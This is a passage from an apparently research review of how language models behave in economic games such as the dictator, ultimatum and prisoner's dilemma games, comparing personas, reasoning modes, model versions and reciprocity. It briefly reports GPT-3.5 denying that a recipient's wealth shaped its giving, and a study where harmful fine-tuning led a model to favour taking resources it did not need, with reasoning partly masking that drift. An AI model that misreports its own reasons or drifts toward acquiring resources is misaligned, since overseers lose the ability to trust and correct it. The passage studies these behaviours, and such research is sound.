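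Most of these models therefore still choose the equal split when the prompt is reworded, but the tendency to give more than half does not persist. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may treat fairness as a safe answer or may have no self-interest to weigh against it. A model has no use for $10, and their default prompt includes no instruction to act as if it did.

In an earlier and much smaller study, *Prompting Fairness* (Henry, 2024), GPT-3.5 gave exactly $50 out of $100 in every round until Henry assigned it a persona and told it about the recipient. As a human resources executive, it still gave $50 to a recipient in need, but gave a millionaire less than $50 in six of ten rounds. As a rancher, it gave the millionaire less than $50 in eight of ten rounds, and once gave a needy recipient all $100. Ten rounds are too few to say whether the occupation mattered. Giving less to a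 millionaire is reasonable, but when Henry asked, the model denied that the recipient's wealth had affected its decision.

### Profiles of real people

Researchers who use models as stand-ins for people need a realistic range of answers as well as a realistic average. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) tried to produce that range by giving 1,000 copies of a model the profiles of 1,000 participants in an American survey. Each profile combined demographic details with six or 21 measures of economic behaviour, such as altruism, trust and dislike of having less than others. As proposers, the models divided 100 coins. As responders, they decided whether to accept 1,000 offers drawn from an earlier human experiment.

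The table gives the Wasserstein distance, in hundredths, between the models' behaviour and people's. This is the smallest average amount that the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | Role | No profile | 6 measures | 21 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
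| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The better of the two profiles reduced the responders' distance from people by 58 to 69%, but the proposers' by only 14 to 33%. All three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins without profiles, but with them, acceptance rose more gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time without a profile and mostly 50 with one, so its offers did not become much more varied.

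The improvement is hard to attribute to the content of the profiles. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so copies with identical prompts would give nearly the same answers. Any text that varied between copies might have spread out their answers and brought them closer to the human range. Some of the measures also describe a person's taste for fairness or punishment, which nearly tells a responder how to play. Giving each copy a different profile of similar length, unrelated to fairness, would show how much the content matters.

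### Personality traits

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a personality prompt shifts responders' choices in the same direction as the corresponding trait does in people. They gave seven models nine levels of agreeableness or openness by attaching qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to adjectives linked with the trait. At each trait level, each model responded 50 times to each offer from a total of $10.

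In a human study by Mehta (2007), people who scored higher on agreeableness or openness accepted unfair offers more often. Greater agreeableness also made the models more willing to accept, but greater openness made all seven less willing. In every model except GPT-4, acceptance sometimes reversed direction from one trait level to the next.

Rewording did not remove the mismatch. Zakazov and colleagues introduced the personality to GPT-4o-mini in five ways and found largely the same pattern, including the reversed effect of openness. The models also answered personality questionnaires in line with their assigned traits, so a developer who relied on a questionnaire would have missed the problem. The human benchmark is not very strong because it comes from one study in a doctoral dissertation. A person who scores high on openness may also have little in common with a character described as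 "extremely" open.

In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a trait numerically. They wrote two descriptions of each trait, one very high and one very low. For each token, they calculated the model's probabilities under both descriptions, combined them as P(high) + λ[P(high) − P(low)], and converted the results back into probabilities. Raising λ should make the model's behavior match the high description more closely.

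The model divided $100 with a coworker at seven values of λ, from −30 to 30. The correlation between λ and the amount given was 0.74 for honesty-humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits rank in the same order in human studies. But the high honesty-humility description includes never taking advantage of others, so some of its effect on giving is close to following an instruction.

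The experiment is also weaker evidence of fine control than it appears. In the formula, λ = 0 leaves only the high description and λ = −1 leaves only the low one. None of the seven values tested lies between them, and six exaggerate the contrast. The correlations therefore show a trend across exaggerated personalities, but not how the model would act with a moderate amount of a trait.

Other prompts can also change responders' decisions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected more offers under sadness or disgust than in a neutral state, as people do. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from published accounts of the ultimatum game. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave models dark personality traits and found that changing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made very little difference. They interpret the models'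 behaviour as regular responses to prompts, without genuine motives.

### Internal features that affect giving

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to find what causes it to give money. They used minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single word. One prompt began "You are a generous decision maker" and the other "You are a selfish decision maker", and both then asked how much of $100 to give to another player.

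The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt, 46.4% with no adjective and 22.1% under the selfish prompt. The word "generous" therefore raised giving by less than three percentage points, while "selfish" lowered it by about 24. The model gave more under the generous version in all eight variations of the pair, which changed the sum, the adjectives or the task description.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the model's internal states under the two prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a sum of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. They kept the features that contributed strongly, and in the same direction, to the difference between generous and selfish prompts in the original pair and all eight variations. They studied the top 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total. These were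 most common around layer 20 of 32.

To find out what these features do, Zhang and colleagues checked which other tasks activated them. One group of 327 was relatively more active in quick judgements about sentiment, stereotypes or common misconceptions, and another group of 328 in problems that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers call the groups System 1 and System 2, after the distinction between fast and slow human thinking, but do not claim that the model thinks this way. Features linked to self-interest made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, while features linked to fairness did the same for words such as "split" and "equal".

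To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced the System 2 features' activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. The same replacement reduced giving by 1.0 point for System 1 features and 0.6 points for an equally large random set of the remaining candidates. Replacing the selfish prompt's values with the generous prompt's values raised giving under the selfish prompt.

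They also combined the differences in both groups of features into one direction and added it to the model's internal state under the neutral prompt. This moved gifts towards an equal split or towards zero, depending on the direction's sign. The direction also worked in games that were not used to find it. In the trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. The model invested 16.4% without intervention, 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. Contributions to public goods and offers in the ultimatum game moved the same way. By contrast, the cooperation direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in a similar model did not carry over to the stag hunt.

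This is good evidence that the features help determine the model's answers, but it is less clear that they represent altruism. When pushed towards generosity, the model set a higher minimum acceptable offer as a responder. A generous responder would have no reason to demand more, though one that favoured equal division might.

The design also leaves open the simpler explanation that the direction partly encodes the size of the answer, because the model answered every game with a number, and a larger number always counted as more generous or more fair. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, whose answers barely changed, but a puzzle with one correct answer may resist a push that would change a free choice. Gifts moved towards half, not towards the whole sum, which counts against a simple preference for larger numbers. Asking the model how much it would keep, so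 that the generous answer is the smaller number, would be a more direct test.

### Do cooperative models also share?

Equal splits look steadier than cooperation when only the wording changes. Most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested kept the equal split as their typical answer, whereas Ye and colleagues found that changing the layout of a persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by about 75 percentage points. The comparison is indirect because these studies used different models and none tested both kinds of game with the same rewordings. The games also differ in ways that favour steadier choices by the dictator, who decides once and has no partner to react to. Ye and colleagues also told their players to maximise their own points, which Einwiller and colleagues did not.

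Sharing varies much more across models. DeepSeek V3 usually split the money equally in one study, while DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly all of it in another, but the two studies also used different prompts.

Personas also seem to affect giving more predictably than cooperation. The word "selfish" sharply lowered gifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised cooperation in several of the models that Han and colleagues tested. It is hard to misunderstand what selfishness requires in a dictator game, whereas the interrogation game had confusing penalties and an ambiguous idea of cooperation.

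Affonso tested the same models in cooperation games and ultimatum games. Anthropic's six models offered 40 to 50% in the ultimatum games, although their cooperation rates ranged from 39.3% to 71.5%. Offers varied much less than cooperation, but a less generous model may still offer a large share to avoid rejection. OpenAI's newest models offered less. They include GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest cooperation rate and the lowest trust score in the study.

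Affonso argues that cooperation and hard bargaining are independent, based on the Nash demand game, in which two players each name a share and get it only if the shares fit within the total. When models played one another, their average demands fell between 32% and 51%, regardless of their cooperation rates. But those games left out Anthropic's four frontier models, which cooperate around 70% of the time. The Anthropic models that did play demanded 32 to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests some connection between cooperating and asking for less. Even a selfish player has reason to keep its demand near half, because a larger one risks leaving it with nothing. Similar demands therefore do not show that the models are equally fair.

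## Model versions, providers and added reasoning

An agent can play differently after a company moves it to a newer model, even if the prompt stays the same. Affonso measured such differences by giving 25 models from seven developers the same 38 games and labeling the options with the same sets of neutral letters.

The models behaved similarly in coordination games but very differently in cooperation games. The standard deviation divided by the mean is 0.06 for their coordination rates and about 0.5 for their cooperation rates. Cooperation rates run from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer best predicts how much a model cooperates, and that cooperation shifts unpredictably between generations. The evidence is better for the shifts than for the developer's influence.

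### Ten games in one number

These percentages are averages over ten games, although one of Affonso's figures labels them as cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of people go.

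Cooperation means different things in these games. A player who stays away from a bar that turns out to be crowded gives up nothing. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets none. Their total is one point more than two cooperators would earn, so a pair that took turns exploiting each other would do better than a pair that always cooperated. The usual definition of the game rules this out. Small differences in the averages therefore mean little, but the mix of games can't explain a 70-point gap between two models.

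### Developers and opponents

Affonso's experiment has two parts. In one, 16 mostly cheaper models played against fixed strategies and one another, with five trials per combination. In the other, nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, faced opponents who cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could react to, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models. Both models mostly return cooperation and punish defection, so their cooperation rates depend a good deal on their opponents. If Haiku had responded to its opponents' moves in the same way but they had cooperated 72% of the time, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, closing nearly half of its gap with Opus. Some of the difference in the opponents' cooperation resulted from Opus's own play,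 because a strategy like tit-for-tat cooperates more with a cooperative player. Still, the data give little support to Affonso's suggestion that cooperation grows with capability among Anthropic's models.

Affonso also reports that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does, but the table he cites contains only averages for each developer. In a rough calculation from his published rates, grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40% of the variance in their cooperation rates. Grouping them by which part of the experiment they were in accounts for about 36%, even though there are only two groups instead of seven.

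Comparisons within one part are safer. Among the nine frontier models, Anthropic's four cooperate 69 to 72% of the time, and the five from OpenAI and Google cooperate 23 to 56% of the time. These nine did not all play the same set of games, since the number of cooperation games per model ranges from 56 to 90. Among the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates 40% of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's larger models cooperate more than OpenAI's and Google's against fixed strategies, but not the claim that the developer has a general effect.

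The models' written reasoning shows the same pattern. Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 passages and found that it differed 1.33 times as much between models from different developers as between models from the same developer. Without Anthropic's models the ratio fell to 1.0, so the remaining models were no closer in vocabulary to models from their own developer than to models from other developers.

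It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold with a different prompt. Affonso registered further tests with cover stories, different stated goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale.

### From one release to the next

Each row of the table gives Affonso's rates for models of the same line, in order of release. All the rates in a row come from the same part of the experiment.

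| Line | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
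| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso describes a steady decline in cooperation across OpenAI models from 50.3% to 1.5%, but the series starts with a mini model and ends with a smaller nano model. Size matters, since GPT-4.1 Nano cooperated far less than GPT-4.1 Mini. Among mini models alone, cooperation still fell by 44 percentage points, which is much too large a drop to be noise with more than 400 games per model.

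He also writes that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. His own rates imply that defection rose from about 50% to 94%, less than double. The figure of 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by that of GPT-5 Nano, a different model.

Cooperation does not decline steadily across OpenAI's full-size models. GPT-5.3 cooperates less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 cooperates nearly as often as GPT-4.1. Affonso attributes the recovery to GPT-5.4 being larger than the mini and nano models, but this does not explain the low rate of GPT-5.3, which is also a full-size model.

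Google's Flash models became more cooperative with each generation, first by 20 percentage points and then by 28. Gemini 3 Pro had a similar cooperation rate, which Affonso takes as a sign that the increase extends beyond the Flash line. However, the rate fell by about 20 points in the next Pro release. The size of that fall is uncertain because the two rates come from only 61 and 56 games, but their 95% confidence intervals (47 to 65% and 26 to 46%) do not overlap.

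For both OpenAI and Google, the rates in one release were a poor predictor of the rates in the next. Anthropic's rates look more stable, but each of its model lines has only two releases, and two releases can have the same average over ten rounds while playing those rounds differently.

### The last round

Most games had a known length of ten rounds, so the models could identify when defection no longer risked retaliation. The table gives cooperation rates in three of those rounds for eight of the models.

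| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three patterns: some models cooperate to the end, some cooperate until round 9 and then defect, and some defect throughout. His exact cut-offs, such as more than 50% cooperation in round 9 followed by less than 10% in round 10, leave out Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also drop to almost no cooperation in round 10, as Gemini 3 Pro does, so last-round defection isn't unique to Google's models.

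For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lack of a drop in cooperation in round 10 is more informative than the level of cooperation, because by round 9 many of the fixed opponents have defected and these models have stopped cooperating with them. The end of the game makes no visible difference to how they treat the other opponents. The models that defect in round 10 behave as a selfish player with a reputation to protect would. Affonso adds that the Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation until round 9 and about strategy and defection in round 10. This fits that reading but doesn't prove that the written reasons produced the choices.

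The overall cooperation rates of the two Sonnet releases differ by only 2 points, but cooperation in the last round rose from 32.2% to 58.9%. A company that checked only the overall rate before upgrading would have seen little change, although the new version was almost twice as likely to cooperate in the last round.

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in eight of the ten games. The exceptions are the shared-resource and bar games, where defection isn't a dominant strategy. Those two account for few of the matches the frontier models played, because Affonso used 13 fixed strategies in each prisoner's dilemma and far fewer in the other games. The prediction also depends on the players knowing when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes a prisoner's dilemma in which models cooperated in 89 to 95% of decisions through the 15th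 and final round. The paper's first version counted this as a departure from equilibrium, but the prompts never gave the number of rounds, and a corrected version withdrew the comparison.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a newer experiment with a different design, also found that models differ most in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played against generous and extortionate partners and explained every decision. They cooperated 91% of the time with the generous partners and 18% with the extortionate ones. A partner's good reputation raised cooperation by about 20 points, while its displayed emotion had no detectable effect. All three models followed these patterns.

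### Models that reason before they answer

New releases often add reasoning, meaning the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Some experiments with people have linked quick decisions to cooperation and slower ones to selfishness, though researchers dispute the interpretation. Li and Shirado (2025) looked for the same pattern in language models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*.

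The first test used GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, in a single round of a four-player public goods game. Contributions were doubled and split equally, so each token returned half a token to its contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 when it first worked through a list of sub-problems in 15 steps. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider an initial answer reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

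GPT-4o also wrote the sub-problems, and in one example the last one was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. So at least some of the steps gave the model a goal as well as prompting it to reason more. A list that ended with a step to consider the group's total earnings might have had a different effect.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model without reasoning and the second for the one with it.

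| Pair | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation and giving are lower with reasoning in every pair, but three of the pairs consist of separate models, whose training may differ in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison, because the user can switch extended thinking on or off. With it on, cooperation drops by only 4 to 6 points, though gifts shrink by about a fifth. The steep drops in the OpenAI and Google pairs may be due as much to the training of the reasoning models as to the reasoning itself.

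Added reasoning affects punishment less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google spent less on punishing people who broke a norm of cooperation. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than DeepSeek-V3 when it was the victim, but slightly more when it was an observer. It also set a higher minimum offer in the ultimatum game, 22% of the money compared with 10% for DeepSeek-V3.

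### More effort in a repeated game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The prompts gave the agents no goal.

Four models without built-in reasoning contributed 14 to 19 tokens per round on average. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview averaged 5.4 and 9.2. In more than half of cases, they gave 5 tokens or fewer, which the study counts as free riding.

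Another OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, has three settings for how long it reasons, and its results only partly fit the paper's title. Average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though contributions at the high setting varied so widely that the increase from medium to high is uncertain. The high setting brought both more large contributions and more free riding. Agents gave at least 15 tokens in 66% of cases but free rode, giving 5 or fewer, in 30%, compared with 7% at low and none at medium. Earnings per round fell from 43.7 tokens at low to 41.5 at medium and 37.0 at high, and the agents punished one another more for each reward they gave. At the high setting, they earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished.

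Affonso tested two models with reasoning switched on and off and found almost no difference in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with reasoning off and 39.3% with it on, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time with it off and 26.5% with it on. The models usually wrote some visible reasoning even with the setting off, so the test compares more reasoning with less, and an effect that appears within the first few steps would be hard to detect.

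### Three ways of answering the same prompt

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models give a single word, reason step by step, or use a private scratchpad before choosing, and changed nothing else. The cooperation rates in the table are approximate. They are half the study's distances from equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, and they slightly overstate the average cooperation rate if the two players cooperate at different rates.

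| Model | Single word | Step by step | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

Reasoning alone can have a very large effect. It moves Llama-3-70B from constant cooperation to almost constant defection with no change in the model's training. The scratchpad results are much less regular. For the three larger models, they varied so much between runs that the averages are a poor guide to any one game. It is also unclear why private reasoning should lead to more cooperation than step-by-step reasoning.

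The prompt's hint about the equilibrium had little effect on the larger models' one-word answers, but these models may use it more when they reason. Llama-3-70B may have defected because it worked through the payoffs or because it repeated an answer already in the prompt.

Reasoning did not generally bring the models closer to equilibrium either. In the stag hunt, all four models coordinated almost perfectly when they answered in one word and somewhat worse when they reasoned step by step. In the Battle of the Sexes, three of the four did worse with reasoning. The pairs had usually settled on the first player's preferred outcome when they answered in one word, but with reasoning the second player began to hold out for its own.

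### Does reasoning remove a norm?

The drop in cooperation has two possible explanations. The model may start with a norm of cooperation, which reasoning about its own payoff then overrides. Or it may have answered quickly without considering the payoffs, in which case it never really chose cooperation over self-interest.

Several results favour the second explanation. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested gave much less cooperative one-word answers when only the names of the options changed. That looks more like a response to a word than a considered preference for mutual benefit. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B without reasoning cooperated in 100% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions, however much of the game's history the prompt contained.

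Reasoning models can also cooperate when the payoffs favour it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments where players in a prisoner's dilemma learned how similar they were to their partner. If the partner is likely to make the same choice, cooperation can be the better option even for a selfish player. According to the paper's formal model, cooperation becomes the better option above 50% similarity with the standard payoffs, and above 20% or 10% when the reward for mutual cooperation is higher. The models' choices followed these thresholds fairly well. The pattern held when Gemini was run at four levels of reasoning effort, and the switch from defection to cooperation was sharper at the highest level.

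In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that six recent models defected throughout one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning, so switching off reasoning does not restore cooperation in every model. The same models cooperated far more when the researchers changed the game so that cooperation could be an equilibrium, for example by letting players sign contracts that moved payments between them. Most of the models' written justifications appealed at least partly to self-interest. The models had been instructed to pursue selfish goals, so they were following the prompt when they defected in the unmodified games.

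But reasoning doesn't reliably make models better at pursuing their own payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told each copy of a model to maximise its total over a repeated game of unknown length. Two copies of Llama-3-70B earned 150 points each over 50 rounds when they answered in one word, but only about 50 each when they reasoned step by step. The model applied the standard analysis of a single round to a repeated game, which lowered its score.

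OpenAI's o3 made a similar mistake in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents could meet one another's requests without losing anything themselves. Unconditional help was the best policy, yet 39.3% of o3's private thoughts contained explicit reasoning about withholding help or bargaining with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote down their thoughts before acting, but none of those thoughts contained such reasoning, so writing out reasons doesn't push every model towards hard bargaining.

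Models also keep much of their generosity when they reason. The reasoning models in Li and Shirado's dictator game gave away 28 to 42% of the money, about as much as people give or more. They should have kept everything if reasoning simply removed norms. DeepSeek-R1 kept almost everything in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, which used instructions from a study designed to draw low offers, so how much reasoning models give also depends on the prompt.

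These results suggest that reasoning makes the stated payoffs influence the answer more, which often lowers cooperation in single-round games. Models that reason don't always use the payoffs well, though, and some keep cooperating anyway. To separate the two explanations properly, an experimenter could take one model, switch its reasoning on and off, and gradually change the payoffs until cooperation becomes the selfish choice. If quick answers ignore the payoffs, cooperation should change with the payoffs only when reasoning is on.

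Such an experiment would also need a control in which meaningless text replaces the reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which a growing share was harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers to other questions became steadily worse, including questions about whether it would take resources it did not need. With reasoning on, they barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. Here reasoning held back selfish behaviour instead of producing it. Meaningless text in the reasoning phase also hid some of the change, about half as much as real reasoning did. A drop in cooperation after a reasoning phase might likewise come partly from the presence of extra text, whatever it says, and none of the game experiments described here used filler text to test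 this.

### One model in several experiments

Differences between versions are hard to interpret if the same version behaves differently across experiments. Llama-3.3-70B is among the least cooperative models in Affonso's study, with a cooperation rate of 19.9%. But it cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, and it contributed 94% of its tokens, the most of any model tested, in the public goods game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

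It is just as hard to say how cooperative DeepSeek-V3 is. It cooperated in 3% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study and 31% of decisions in Affonso's, and contributed 72% of its tokens in a study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents with selfish personas played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and could send each other messages. In the final round, the agents cooperated at least 88% of the time when the messages were numbers but only 18% of the time when the messages were sentences.

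These studies use different games, opponents and prompts, so no single feature explains the spread. For Llama-3.3-70B, Affonso's neutral letters are a plausible cause, given how much neutral labels lowered cooperation in an earlier 70B Llama model. Written reasoning is a less likely explanation, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked their agents to justify each decision. These two models vary between experiments about as much as Affonso's 25 models vary from one another. His ranking is good evidence of how the models compare on his prompts, but much weaker evidence of which would cooperate more in other experiments.

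### One version on different dates

A fixed model version should at least behave the same way from month to month. The most direct check would be to repeat the same cooperation games at intervals on one dated release. The closest evidence comes from moral questions and shopping.

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), one fixed release of GPT-4o answered "Yes" to a moral dilemma about a runaway trolley in 30.3% of trials on 5 March and 14% on 14 March. The prompt was identical, and the rate was stable within each session. The model had supposedly not changed, so the software and hardware that serve it may have caused the difference.

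*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar shift in a Claude model between June and August, although Anthropic states that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. One component of the model's bias halved while another was unchanged. The model itself controls when it reasons at length. It did so in 59% of the June trials, and in every trial of the closest match to June's behaviour that the study could find in August. Because reasoning can strongly affect cooperation, a change of this kind could alter an agent's play without a new release.

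Some models change less over time. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop on a mock website that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They ran the same experiments in early August and late September 2025 and found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more likely to choose from the top row, but its other preferences kept the same direction.

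A new release of the same model had a larger effect. While the study was under way, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Allouah and colleagues repeated some of the experiments. The products and their descriptions were the same, yet one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, but with the official release, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its odds of selection by about 80%.

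## Mixed populations of agents

The same model version can play very differently depending on which agents it meets. In a repeated game, each agent's prompt includes the history of moves, so one agent's move can change its partner's next move, which can in turn change the first agent's. A small difference between agents can therefore grow from round to round.

### How one move affects the next

Affonso measured how often each model cooperates immediately after its opponent has cooperated, and how often immediately after its opponent has defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates are 92.8% and 4.5%. Suppose it meets a partner that cooperates at random 90% of the time, whatever Claude does. Claude's expected cooperation rate is then

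0.9 × 92.8% + 0.1 × 4.5% ≈ 84%.

If the partner cooperates only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives

0.1 × 92.8% + 0.9 × 4.5% ≈ 13%.

The two rates are 71 percentage points apart, although Claude's disposition is the same in both cases. Both rates exclude the first round, in which Claude always cooperated. With that round included, the ten-round averages are 86% and 22%. Each extra percentage point of cooperation by the partner adds 0.883 points to Claude's rate. Affonso calls this number, the gap between 92.8% and 4.5%, the reciprocity index.

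The effect grows if the partner also responds to Claude. Suppose two agents both have Claude's reciprocity index, and a change to one agent's prompt makes it one percentage point more likely to cooperate in every round, whatever its partner has just done. Its partner then cooperates 0.88 points more often, which raises the first agent's rate by another 0.78 points. As this repeats, the first agent's rate rises by 1 + 0.78 + 0.61 + …, or about 4.5 points in total, and its partner's rises by about 4. If both agents are affected by the change, as they would be if they were copies with the same prompt, both rates rise by about 8.5 points. Roughly two-thirds of the effect appears by round 10. This kind of feedback helps explain why the layout of a persona affected GPT-5.2 much more against a copy of itself than against scripted partners.

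Feedback can also reduce cooperation. Two copies that responded at Claude Opus 4.6's rates and both opened with cooperation would cooperate about 59% of the time in round 10 and 38% in the long run. Cooperation falls because occasional defections after a cooperative move lead to retaliation, and forgiveness is rare. Once both have defected, there is a 9% chance that at least one cooperates in the next round, so a run of mutual defection lasts about 11 rounds on average. This much forgiveness prevents permanent mutual defection, as Affonso suggests, but in a ten-round game it would often come too late.

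The long-run figure is very uncertain. The 4.5% is eight cooperative choices out of 179, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9%, so the long-run cooperation rate could be anywhere from 24% to 54%. The rates also come from play against fixed strategies in ten different games, and the calculation assumes that Claude looks back only one round. The example explains how feedback works, but it doesn't reliably predict how two copies would play.

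### Reciprocity in other models

The first two numeric columns in the table are Affonso's measurements. The last two come from applying the calculation above to partners that cooperate at random.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partner cooperates 90% | Partner cooperates 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 84% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 75% | 9% |
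| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 62% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 59% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 48% | 26% |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 46% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% | 1% |

How the models rank on cooperation depends on the partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates more than any other model in the table when its partner mostly cooperates, but less than GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Ministral 14B and Llama 3.3 70B when its partner mostly defects.

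The models also differ in how much they amplify a change. Two agents with Ministral's reciprocity index of 0.24 would amplify a one-point change in one of them to only 1.06 points. A population of such agents would be much steadier than one of Claudes, but less able to reward cooperation.

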